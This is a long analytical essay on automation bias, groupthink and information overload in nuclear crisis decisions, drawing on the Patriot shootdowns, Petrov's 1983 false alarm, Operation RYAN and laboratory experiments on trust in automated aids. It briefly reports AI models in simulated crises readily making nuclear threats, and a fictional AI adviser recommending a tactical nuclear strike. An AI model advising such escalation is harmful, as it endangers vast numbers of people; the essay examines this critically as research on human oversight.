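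The Army had given Patriot operators reasons to trust the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default and stressed how little time a crew would have against a ballistic missile. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Critics said the training relied on rote drills and gave crews no practice in using judgment. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a description of operators biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical failures. It found the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission.

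The Patriot operators may have been doing roughly what the Army had taught them, although researchers often cite the shootdowns as examples of automation bias and the outcome fits a commission error. In their West Point study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin distinguish an individual's bias from a rule to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. By that distinction, much of the excessive trust in Patriot was Army policy. A more sceptical operator would still have needed time and an independent way to identify the aircraft.

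People who distrust their equipment may still fire. The Navy taught crews of its similar Aegis system that people should make the decisions and that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might well malfunction. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, a 1991 training manual advised crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. If there was no time and no correct reply, they had to assume that it was an enemy, so crews following this advice would shoot despite distrusting the equipment.

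### Petrov's false alarm in 1983

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when the Oko satellites signalled that the United States had launched missiles. He judged the alarm false and called army headquarters to report a malfunction, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for a launch.

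Petrov had good reasons to doubt the alarm. The Stanley Center, an American peace and security organisation, stresses that the satellites showed only a few missiles, whereas he expected a real American attack to be massive. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that he knew the system was new and untested. Ground radar had also not confirmed the launches.

By Bayes' rule, the small number of missiles was evidence of a false alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a faulty satellite would show a handful of missiles 90 percent of the time, while a real attack would begin that way 5 percent of the time. A handful would then be 18 times as likely from a fault as from an attack, and someone who had thought the two equally likely beforehand should put the chance of an attack at about 5 percent. The argument depends on Petrov having understood American plans correctly, because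 a small strike intended to kill the Soviet leadership might have looked much the same on his screen.

Petrov compared the warning system's output with what a real attack should look like and with what he knew about the system's reliability. This makes the case an example of calibrated reliance rather than of a person following intuition against a machine, though we know his reasoning mainly from what he said years later, when it was clear that he had been right.

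How much depended on Petrov is uncertain. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* claims that a retaliatory strike "would have been almost certain" if he had reported an attack, given how bad relations were in 1983. That is a strong claim, because Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors, the General Staff and the Soviet leadership would have had to accept his report and act on it while radar showed nothing. American officers had dealt with several false alarms in 1979 and 1980 without coming near a launch order, although Soviet officers in 1983 might have been readier to believe one. The Stanley Center makes the more modest claim that another officer might well have trusted the system and reported an attack. That would have removed one of several safeguards at a dangerous time.

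The Patriot operators who trusted their system and Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted his, faced circumstances too different for their decisions to show that he was more independent-minded. A Patriot crew facing a real missile could have died waiting for more evidence. Petrov could report a malfunction knowing that radar would soon detect any real missiles. The Army had also drilled its operators to trust a system with a good reputation, while Petrov knew that his was unproven. They might have decided differently in each other's place.

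An officer assessing a first nuclear alert usually has another command post or sensor to consult, as Petrov did. A president considering launch on warning is in a position closer to the Patriot crew's, because waiting could mean losing the weapons. Neither incident shows how often people are right to trust machines, because an operator who confirms a correct warning rarely gets public attention.

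### Would a leader ever defer to a machine?

Some sceptics think that presidents, unlike students, cadets and missile crews, would resist automation bias. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that political leaders would neither hand over nuclear decisions to a machine nor blindly follow its advice against their own judgment. According to the essay, people who reach high office rarely lack self-confidence. Democratic leaders who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war would face a public outcry, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power over anything important. The essay adds that an enemy could manipulate an AI's inputs and that there are no data from past nuclear wars on which to train it.

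The AI Frontiers essay is fairly convincing that countries are not handing the launch decision to AI. American legislation for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. The essay also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, though published requests are weak evidence about secret programmes. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, whose research the essay uses as an example of misplaced alarm, agrees. Futurism reports that he told New Scientist he did not think anyone was realistically turning over the keys to the silos.

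Payne's study has become part of this argument although it tested something else. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, three AI models played 21 simulated crises, and both sides used nuclear signalling in 95 percent of the games. The essay describes this as reaching for the nuclear trigger, but the university reports that the models readily made threats, used tactical nuclear weapons less often and rarely fought full-scale nuclear war. As Computer Weekly points out, the study did not directly examine automation bias. It can show how a model might advise a leader, but not whether the leader would follow that advice.

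The essay goes too far in suggesting that leaders would never consider delegation. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a "dead hand", an automated system to ensure retaliation. The article also describes a motive for automation unrelated to self-doubt. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but it may become more believable if a computer would carry it out automatically. A very confident leader could find that attractive. Lowther and McGiffin are analysts, however, and no American administration has adopted their proposal.

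The experiments give the sceptics some support on whether people follow a machine's advice. Of the 35 people in Burga's study whose AI had always been right, 24 refused to launch when it recommended a strike. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had done well when practising were less likely to change their answers. Leaders are probably more self-confident than most participants, and would have much more reason to hesitate.

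But the practice scores reflected feedback on the actual task. No president has practised on real nuclear attacks and learned the results, so a president's confidence may have little to do with skill. A leader who is sure that an attack has begun might even reject a machine's correct assessment that the alarm is false.

The essay supports its prediction of an outcry with a survey in which only 3 percent of Americans thought people should trust information from AI almost all the time. Such attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour. The students in Skitka's simulator underestimated how reliable their aid was and still failed to check it. According to the essay, American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and passed them on, which required them to believe a picture but not to decide to trust AI.

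The sceptics' wording also leaves out the most likely way for a machine to influence a president. They doubt that leaders would follow advice *contrary to their own judgment*, but Burga's reliable AI raised people's own estimates of the danger. People whose judgment has already shifted see no conflict with the machine's advice. In a real crisis, the shift could happen further down the chain of command, through the indirect influence that Shanahan expects. A president who would never obey a computer could still approve a strike based on the resulting briefing.

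## How overload, groupthink and automation bias affect one another

A president who hears a briefing shaped by software would probably want to know whether the advisers agree with it. If they all relied on the same software, their agreement is weak evidence that the briefing is right. This is the last step in an argument that overload, groupthink and automation bias make one another worse.

The argument starts with staff who have more information than they can read and so rely on a machine's summary. The summary leaves out data that conflict with its conclusion. The advisers who read it agree with one another because they have all read the same thing. Their agreement makes the machine look right, and nobody goes back to the original data.

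The failures compound in this way only if all four steps hold. If each step held in 80 percent of crises (an invented figure), independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 41 percent. A single step can still do harm, since a summary that omits a radar reading can mislead a president with one adviser as easily as one with five.

### Do overloaded people lean on the machine?

The best support for the first step comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's review, which found complacency when several tasks competed for people's attention. Participants in Burga's simulated crisis had only 105 seconds for 25 indicators, but no group had more time or fewer indicators, so the results can't show whether time pressure made people rely on the AI.

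A machine may also fail to relieve the overload that led people to rely on it. In Skitka's first simulator experiment, students with the automated aid were not significantly better than unaided students at keeping the symbol on its moving target. They found the task just as difficult and reported making as much effort.

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, suggest that AI could slow decisions down rather than tempt people into quick ones. For the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, they asked technology and regional experts to work through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan with an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system behind the assistant. Consulting it took time because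 they also wanted to understand its reasons and compare its proposals with the opinions of the people around the table.

AI can also create more material for officials to check. The Taiwan scenario included a fake video of China's security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to work out whether it was real, and even after they exposed it, the public might demand a tougher response.

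Even an accurate summary takes time to read. If each report takes ten seconds, an officer with ten minutes can read 60 out of 90. If reading a summary takes one of those minutes, the officer can read only 54. The summary is still worth reading if it shows which 54 matter most, but not if the officer has to read the reports anyway to find out whether to trust it.

The Taiwan exercise is weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI during a missile warning. The experts were responding to an imaginary system, there was no comparison group without one, and a blockade leaves far more time than a missile attack. They had also never used the assistant before. Staff who had seen a system succeed for years would have less reason to ask how it worked, and Burga's participants became more willing to follow an AI after only four successes. So even if people question an unfamiliar AI at length in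 a slow crisis, they might accept a familiar one without question when they have little time.

Evidence from courts also suggests that people do not necessarily follow a machine's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that algorithmic risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But judges usually have more than a few minutes to decide, so this is stronger evidence against a general habit of deferring to machines than against deference under overload.

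### What a summary can hide

A summary has to leave things out, and the danger is that it will leave out something that would have changed the reader's mind. Suppose software combines two sensors and reports a 67 percent chance of an attack. Before the alarm, an attack and a false alarm seemed equally likely. The satellite's reading is 18 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm, while the radar's reading is 9 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack. Together they make an attack twice as likely as a false alarm, hence the 67 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

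A single weak reading, twice as likely in an attack as in a false alarm, would produce the same 67 percent. An officer who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether the evidence is weak or whether two strong pieces of it conflict. If they conflict, checking one sensor for faults could nearly settle the matter. The chance of an attack would fall to 10 percent if the satellite were faulty and rise to 95 percent if the radar were.

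People leave out conflicting data too. The crew of the *Vincennes* told Admiral Less that an Iranian F-14 was approaching, without mentioning that radar showed the aircraft climbing. Software could do better than a human staff by displaying conflicting sensor readings, or the kind of fact that groups in hidden-profile experiments fail to discuss. A machine's designers largely determine whether its summary hides a conflict, because they choose what it displays.

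People may follow the machine even when the display shows the conflict. The students in Skitka's simulator had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid's messages, yet followed most of its wrong instructions. Participants in the crisis workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe thought graphs, sliders and confidence intervals made an AI's output seem more credible, even when they could not see how the software had produced it.

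### Five advisers and one machine

Suppose a president asks five advisers whether an attack is under way. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and they err independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If all five instead repeat the answer of a machine that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is also right 70 percent of the time, so asking five people is no more accurate than asking the machine alone.

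The president's confidence could be even further off. Suppose an attack and a false alarm seemed equally likely beforehand. If five independent advisers all report an attack, the chance that they are right is 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or 98.6 percent. If they are all repeating the machine, it is 70 percent. A president who mistook repetition for independent agreement would put the chance of a false alarm at about one in seventy instead of three in ten.

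Advisers would probably not copy a machine every time. But if each of them followed it at random half the time and otherwise judged independently, the majority would be right about 75 percent of the time. Even this partial reliance would remove more than half of their advantage over the machine.

One objection is that real advisers are never fully independent. They share sensors, training and intelligence reports, so they would make some of the same mistakes without AI, and the machine would reduce their independence less than the example suggests. Another objection is that the machine may be more accurate than the advisers. If it is right 90 percent of the time, advisers who all follow it will be right more often than the independent majority, which is right 84 percent of the time.

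Even then, independent advisers would help. If the five overruled a machine that is right 90 percent of the time only when at least four of them disagreed with it, they would be right 92.5 percent of the time and would catch just over half of its errors. This works only if they form their opinions before they see the machine's answer and don't tend to be wrong in the same cases as the machine.

The advisers in this example agree only because they used the same source. This is not groupthink as Janis described it, since they may not care about harmony at all. Groupthink could make the problem worse, because an adviser who doubts the machine would also have to contradict four colleagues. But ordering advisers to speak freely would not help if they have no information except the machine's output.

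### Crews and groups in experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person would catch a machine's mistakes instead of copying them in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Forty-eight students used a flight simulator alone, and 96 used it in pairs. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped to watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

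Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. Across one- and two-person crews, the average crew missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

Two people watching independently would miss an event only if both of them missed it. Individuals would then have had to miss about 43 percent of the unannounced events, and pairs about 19 percent, to produce the overall average. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected such a large gap, but it might not have detected a small benefit from having a partner.

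One possible explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share responsibility for a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The co-pilots' multiplication problems may also have left them too little attention for the gauges. If so, this is a small example of workload weakening a human safeguard, consistent with the compounding argument. A companion study at NASA also found automation bias in two-person pilot crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

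Skitka's pairs had little time to debate. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had groups discuss each decision until they agreed. The researchers recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Ninety-three worked alone, and the rest in 92 groups of up to three. Everyone saw eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used. Participants first did practice cases to learn how often the program was right, then earned a bonus for each correct answer in the main test.

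Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but groups and individuals were about equally accurate. Following it more often would have made little difference to accuracy, because COMPAS was right about only 57 percent of the defendants in the main test. If a group follows such a program ten percentage points more often in both kinds of case, its accuracy rises by 0.57 × 10 − 0.43 × 10, or 1.4 points. With a program that is right 95 percent of the time, the same change would add nine points. Groups might therefore gain from relying more on a good warning system, while becoming less likely to notice its rare failures.

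In the chat logs, some members used the program's prediction as the starting point for their own opinion, and some groups used it to break a tie, which may explain the extra reliance. Both habits make discussion less likely to catch mistakes, since a disagreement that might have exposed one ends with the machine's answer. Groups whose members judged defendants in different ways relied on the program less, but they were no more accurate. Assignment was not fully random, because people who waited more than five minutes for partners went into the individual condition. But the two sets of people had performed similarly on the practice cases.

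Discussion may have worked better in an actual workplace. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with an algorithm in child protection and suggests that making decisions in teams may have contributed to the algorithm's success. The experiment could not directly compare teams with individuals, so the evidence on team size comes from daily changes in how many people took part.

The two results could both be right if discussion helps mainly when people know different things. The members of Chiang's groups all saw the same eight facts, so they had no new facts to offer one another. People in a child-protection team may know something about a family that their colleagues and the algorithm don't. In a nuclear conference, officers could correct one another if some of them had direct radar data, but not if they had all read only the machine's assessment.

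### Does agreement raise confidence in the machine?

Experiments give less support to the last step of the argument. Chiang and colleagues found that groups reported more confidence than individuals in their decisions when they rejected a wrong prediction, so agreement can strengthen a justified doubt as well as a mistaken belief. Groups also gave COMPAS more credit than individuals did when a correct prediction led to a correct decision, which might make them more willing to trust it next time.

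Pogrebna and Paul's workshop offers some evidence from a simulated nuclear crisis. The European Leadership Network, a network of current and former European leaders that works on security policy, had each group of participants play the crisis three times. In the first round, participants had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussion. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI-based warnings that showed where bias might enter the decision but did not recommend what to do.

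Participants said they took AI output as confirmation when it matched what their group expected and tended to set it aside when it didn't. Few groups recalled asking about the system's assumptions or how they would detect an error in it. Some participants questioned the system, and one complaint was that nobody knew what it was optimising for.

A group that trusts an AI only when it agrees with the group can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose a group rightly believes that there is a 60 percent chance that an alarm is real, and consults an AI that is right 70 percent of the time and whose errors are independent of the group's. If the AI indicates an attack, the group should become 78 percent sure that the alarm is real. If the AI indicates a false alarm, the group should drop to 39 percent. A group that ignores the AI when it indicates a false alarm will stay at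 60 percent instead. The AI will indicate an attack 54 percent of the time, so the group's average confidence will be about 70 percent, but it will be right only 60 percent of the time.

This differs from the compounding argument, in which the machine produces a conclusion and the advisers follow it. At the workshop, the group often formed an opinion first and used the machine to support it. The danger in that case is that people who are already wrong will not change their minds even when the machine is right. A president who heard that both the advisers and the AI predicted an attack would need to know which prediction came first, and what would have happened if the AI had predicted otherwise.

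The workshop can illustrate these patterns but cannot measure them. Pogrebna and Paul do not report the number of participants or any effect sizes, and their findings come from what participants said about the exercise and real crises. Every group played the same scenario in the same order, so practice, fatigue or knowledge of the plot could explain any difference between rounds. Participants had also discussed groupthink and other biases before playing, which may have influenced what they noticed. Many groups disagreed openly, and not everyone saw groupthink in their own discussions.

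### Could a machine break up groupthink?

Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that AI could be used to question a plan that a group has settled on. It might generate unusual options, list criticisms of the favourite or check whether the group has considered the main alternatives. This could also help people who have fixed on the first option they heard. An adviser who reads out an AI-generated objection may risk less than one who makes the same objection personally, which matters in a group where rank keeps people quiet.

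In the same exercise, one expert made the opposite prediction, comparing an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. If people think the system knows everything, an analyst may be as reluctant to contradict it as to contradict Kissinger. Chivvis and Kavanagh also expect the agency that builds the system to gain influence, and point out that the best-funded agencies are likely to build the most capable systems. A Pentagon system might therefore strengthen the Pentagon's position in the discussion while appearing to give neutral advice.

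*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on a limited form of machine dissent. In it, 350 people in 120 groups predicted reoffending with advice from an AI. Participants recorded their own prediction before they saw the AI's. Some groups then discussed the case by themselves, while others had a devil's advocate run by a language model, GPT-3.5. Depending on the version, the devil's advocate challenged either the AI's prediction or the group's majority, and it either asked questions only at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

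Groups were more accurate than unassisted groups when the devil's advocate challenged the AI's prediction and kept replying. The improvement was small, at 0.135 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). Chiang and colleagues tested four versions of the devil's advocate on three measures, which makes twelve comparisons. If no version had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one statistically significant result. The comparisons were not independent, so that figure is a rough guide, but the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

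No version of the devil's advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, which is the main thing a remedy for automation bias should do. The AI was much less accurate for Black defendants with few previous offences, because Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left such defendants out of its training data. The gain in accuracy came mainly from other defendants, so the benefit of the devil's advocate was least clear where the AI was least reliable. A warning system facing an unfamiliar kind of attack could pose a similar problem.

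People who worked with the most successful version rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than unassisted groups did. Being challenged can apparently improve a group's decisions while making its members feel they are doing badly. A leader under pressure might switch off such a system because it seemed to be spoiling the discussion. A newer model than GPT-3.5 might produce more persuasive arguments, but that would be dangerous whenever the original prediction was right.

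### Operation RYAN

A Soviet intelligence operation of the early 1980s resembles parts of the compounding argument. Operation RYAN, run by the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was a worldwide effort to detect Western preparations for a nuclear attack. Moscow told KGB officers abroad which signs to look for and required regular reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues doubted that an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because Moscow expected them. The KGB also compared Soviet and American power using a computer model, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board discussed in a 1990 review that was later declassified.

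The reports show that many sources can appear to agree without adding much evidence. Suppose, again using invented rates, that Moscow believed a KGB station would send an alarming report 90 percent of the time if the West was preparing an attack, and 10 percent of the time if it was not. Starting from a 1 in 100 chance of an attack, two such reports would raise it to 45 percent. But if officers who wanted to please Moscow would send alarming reports 80 percent of the time even when nothing was happening, two reports should raise it only to about 1.3 percent. Treating the reports as independent evidence is the same mistake the president makes by counting five advisers who repeat one machine as five separate judgments, except that here the common source was a set of instructions.

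If Gordievsky's account is right, the officers disagreed privately but reported what their superiors wanted, so this was not groupthink in Janis's sense. Their behavior was closer to the deference that kept Schlesinger quiet in 1961. Leaders in Moscow may have been more sincere in their fears, and reports from officers who did not share those fears could have strengthened them.

The computer's role is harder to judge. The model compared the strength of the two sides, so it could not show whether an attack was about to begin. A result that showed the Soviet Union falling behind might have made its leaders more afraid of an attack and more eager for reports of one, but it is unclear how much the model influenced them. It is also unclear whether the volume of reports overloaded the KGB's analysts, or whether overload led them to rely on the computer. Operation RYAN is therefore better evidence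 for the danger of false agreement than for the whole chain from overload to automation bias.

Soviet fears also did not determine what every officer believed. Petrov dismissed the satellites' warning in September 1983, while Operation RYAN was under way. He could test the alarm against his own knowledge, but an analyst in Moscow who read the RYAN reports had to rely on officers who knew what their superiors wanted to hear.

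## Training for joint human-machine decisions

Petrov doubted the satellite warning because he knew that the system was new and what a real attack should look like. Training is meant to give other people that kind of knowledge before a crisis begins.

*AI In The Line Of Fire* proposes training for commanders and leaders who might take AI advice on nuclear strikes. Its framework has three parts, called the 3Ts. Transparency means that people can understand, trace and review how a system reached its recommendation. Trusted tenets are the values a system should be based on, such as civilian control, proportionality and human dignity. Training would use scenarios in which commanders practise questioning an AI's recommendations. It would also encourage "AI scepticism", which the essay distinguishes from rejecting AI outright.

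The essay presents transparency as a safeguard against misperception and hidden bias. For information overload and groupthink, it relies on training on "the entire human-machine decision-making dynamic", which it claims addresses both. It offers no experimental evidence for this claim and does not explain how the training would reduce either problem.

Training may reduce overload because practice shortens the time each report takes. An officer who cut the time per report from ten seconds to six and a half could read all 90 reports in ten minutes. However, training also teaches people to check the machine, which gives them more to read.

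Training could counter groupthink by making it normal for junior people to contradict a superior or a computer. But it could also teach a team to go through the same steps together and reach the same answer, which is roughly what happens at the end of the essay.

### When every adviser nods

The closing scene is a fictional crisis. In 37 seconds, a president's AI adviser, Prometheus, estimates a 72 percent chance that a foreign missile launch is a test gone wrong. It estimates an 89 percent risk of global nuclear war if she launches on warning, and a 94 percent chance of de-escalation if she raises the alert and waits. It recommends waiting and explains why. Each of the president's advisers consults a personal decision-making model, checks that the inputs and recommended outcomes are consistent, and nods. The president orders no launches.

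The essay presents this as its framework working well. The only open disagreement in the essay comes in the opening scene, which is meant as a warning about a badly run meeting. In that scene, Prometheus recommends a demonstration strike with a tactical nuclear weapon, the defence minister objects, and the intelligence director defends the machine.

The advisers in the closing scene may be right to agree, but their checks seem to overlap a good deal with the machine's work. They look at the same inputs, and Prometheus has learned the leadership's preferences and applies the president's favourite ethical framework, so it will tend to recommend what she already finds acceptable. If the personal models came from the same developer or were trained on the same data, they could also repeat Prometheus's mistakes.

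To find out whether the advisers had checked independently, an investigator would ask whether they wrote down their own estimates before seeing Prometheus's, and what evidence each had that Prometheus did not. The best test would be to watch the same team when Prometheus is wrong. Suppose the advisers all agree with it in 19 of 20 exercises in which it is right, and also in 19 of 20 in which it is wrong. Their agreement then gives no information about whether Prometheus is right, and the president should stay at 72 percent. A team that agreed just as often when Prometheus was right, but in only 2 of 20 exercises when it was wrong, would look the same in the scene, but its agreement should raise her confidence to about 96 percent.

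Deferring to the machine also carries little risk in the story, because the machine recommends waiting. If the advisers had deferred to the recommendation in the opening scene, they would have approved a nuclear strike.

### Four kinds of training

"Training" can mean several things, with different evidence behind them.

| Kind of training | What people practise | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Understanding how AI systems work and where they go wrong | Automation bias |
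| Exposure to failures | Using a system that sometimes fails without notice | Automation bias |
| Crew training | Dividing up tasks, voicing doubts and responding to them | Groupthink, deference and overload |
| Full rehearsal | The whole sequence from sensor to order, with the person who would decide | The way all three failures interact |

### AI literacy

AI literacy courses are based on the assumption that people who expect errors will look for them. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out that operators often form their beliefs about AI from marketing, which stresses superhuman accuracy and plays down weaknesses. They want training to produce "reflective skepticism" as well as "procedural familiarity". The distinction is useful because an officer can quickly learn to operate a display without learning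 when to doubt it.

The closest test is a recent trial with doctors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan to measure automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

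Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If those errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

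Physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training still lost 14 points when given bad advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost as many points, or far more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomized trial with 60 participants, also involved physicians who had trained in AI.

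The 14 points may also overstate how far the errors misled physicians. Those in the second group received three wrong recommendations in place of three correct ones, so even a physician who spotted every error would have had less help than one in the first group. The trial would have needed a third group with no advice on those cases to separate the two effects.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment on two-person crews is more direct evidence, because only some of the students received training about automation bias and the errors it causes. That training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a person can check a wrong instruction but gets no cue when an alarm is missing. AI classes may also partly explain why West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than young civilians did.

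### Letting people see the machine fail

People can also learn about a machine's failures by experiencing them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared experiencing failures with only being warned about them. They had 24 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, and excluded one who did not follow instructions. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at random.

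The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half the students then practised with an aid that overlooked two of ten faults, and the experimenters gave feedback to make sure they noticed. The other half practised with an aid that made no mistakes. In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, overlooked the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

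In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the same kind of simulator to study wrong diagnoses. Their 88 students first learned to find faults without help and had to pass a test. Half of them then saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After five or twenty correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a wrong one.

| Share of people who made the error | Only warned | Had already seen a failure |
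|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues: first overlooked fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Bahner and colleagues: second overlooked fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Bahner and colleagues: wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues: wrong diagnosis | 20.4% | 4.5% |

In the first experiment, most of the students who had only been warned about failures missed the first failure. They did nearly as well as the others on the second, presumably because they had learned from the first, but a warning officer might not have the chance to learn from a missed failure.

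The training helped students only with the kind of failure they had practised. Those who had used an aid that missed faults became better at noticing missed faults, but they accepted the wrong diagnosis as often as everyone else. According to Bahner and colleagues, people in a 2006 experiment who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing. A warning crew that had practised only with false alarms might therefore remain poor at noticing attacks that the software missed.

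The estimates of all these effects are imprecise. The 80 percent figure is evidently eight people out of ten. In the larger experiment, nine of the 44 students who had not seen a failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 3 to 29 percentage points. The case for exposing people to failures rests on several small results that agree, including Burga's finding that people who had seen the AI fail once launched about as rarely as people who had no AI.

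The wrong diagnosis fooled about 74 percent of students in one experiment but at most 27 percent of any group in the other, and this gap is harder to explain. The tasks differed in detail, but Reichenbach and colleagues, who found the lower rate, also accepted only people who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. Skill at the underlying task may protect people as much as any lesson about machines, although neither experiment tested that.

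People can check every necessary reading and still follow a wrong diagnosis. Of the eleven people who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis in the later experiment, six had skipped necessary checks and five had opened every reading they needed. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the gauge had shown a much lower one. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The fifth person remembered the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway. Training in which displays to open would not have helped the other four, because they had already opened them. They might have done better if they had been required to say what each reading meant before moving on.

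Extra checking also takes attention. While the system seemed normal, students who had encountered overlooked faults requested information about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the others. A remedy for automation bias could therefore worsen information overload. In the later experiment, however, people who had seen a failure checked slightly more of the relevant readings without taking significantly longer.

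*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a well-known review by Parasuraman and Manzey, seems to contradict these results by stating that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey also co-authored both spacecraft experiments, and the review is compatible with their results if "prevent" means "eliminate". Two of eleven students with failure experience still missed the first fault that the automation overlooked. The improvement would be welcome in most jobs, but that error rate is high for a nuclear warning post.

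### Training crews to challenge each other

Airlines train pilots in crew resource management, which teaches them to speak up, listen to one another and share tasks. A junior pilot learns to state a concern, give the evidence and suggest an action, and to repeat the concern if the captain does not respond. The captain learns to ask whether others have doubts and to answer them. Dividing the work can also reduce overload, because one pilot can watch the instruments while the other handles the radio.

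Under a crew procedure of this kind, the officer on the *Vincennes* who suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight would also have given his evidence and asked for an altitude check. Captain Rogers would have had to answer or assign someone to look. That would have taken perhaps ten seconds and could have exposed the altitude error.

Researchers cannot easily tell from accident records whether crew training prevents disasters, because accidents are rare and airlines change their aircraft and procedures at the same time as their training. Even if nothing else changed, researchers would need about 350 accidents before the training and 280 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in accidents. They can more easily observe crews in simulators, but a crew that speaks up in front of an instructor may not do so on a routine flight.

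There is little direct evidence on whether such training would help crews resist a machine's wrong advice. In Skitka's study, pairs did no better than individuals, but the co-pilots had other work to do. A fair test would give one crew member the sole job of checking the machine's assessment against the original data, then compare crews that had practised this division of work with crews that had not.

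Junior staff may also have good reasons to stay quiet. Amoroso and colleagues note that a person who wrongly overrides an AI system will be blamed personally, whereas someone who follows its bad advice can blame the machine. An officer who has learned how to voice a doubt can still decide that it is safer not to. Commanders could change that only by treating a reasonable but mistaken challenge as good work, in exercises and on real shifts.

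### Rehearsing with the person who decides

Full rehearsals would reveal problems that arise between people even when each does their job well. For example, a warning officer may report a doubt that an adviser then leaves out of the briefing. A president may ask for the machine's confidence level and learn that nobody present knows how the software calculates it.

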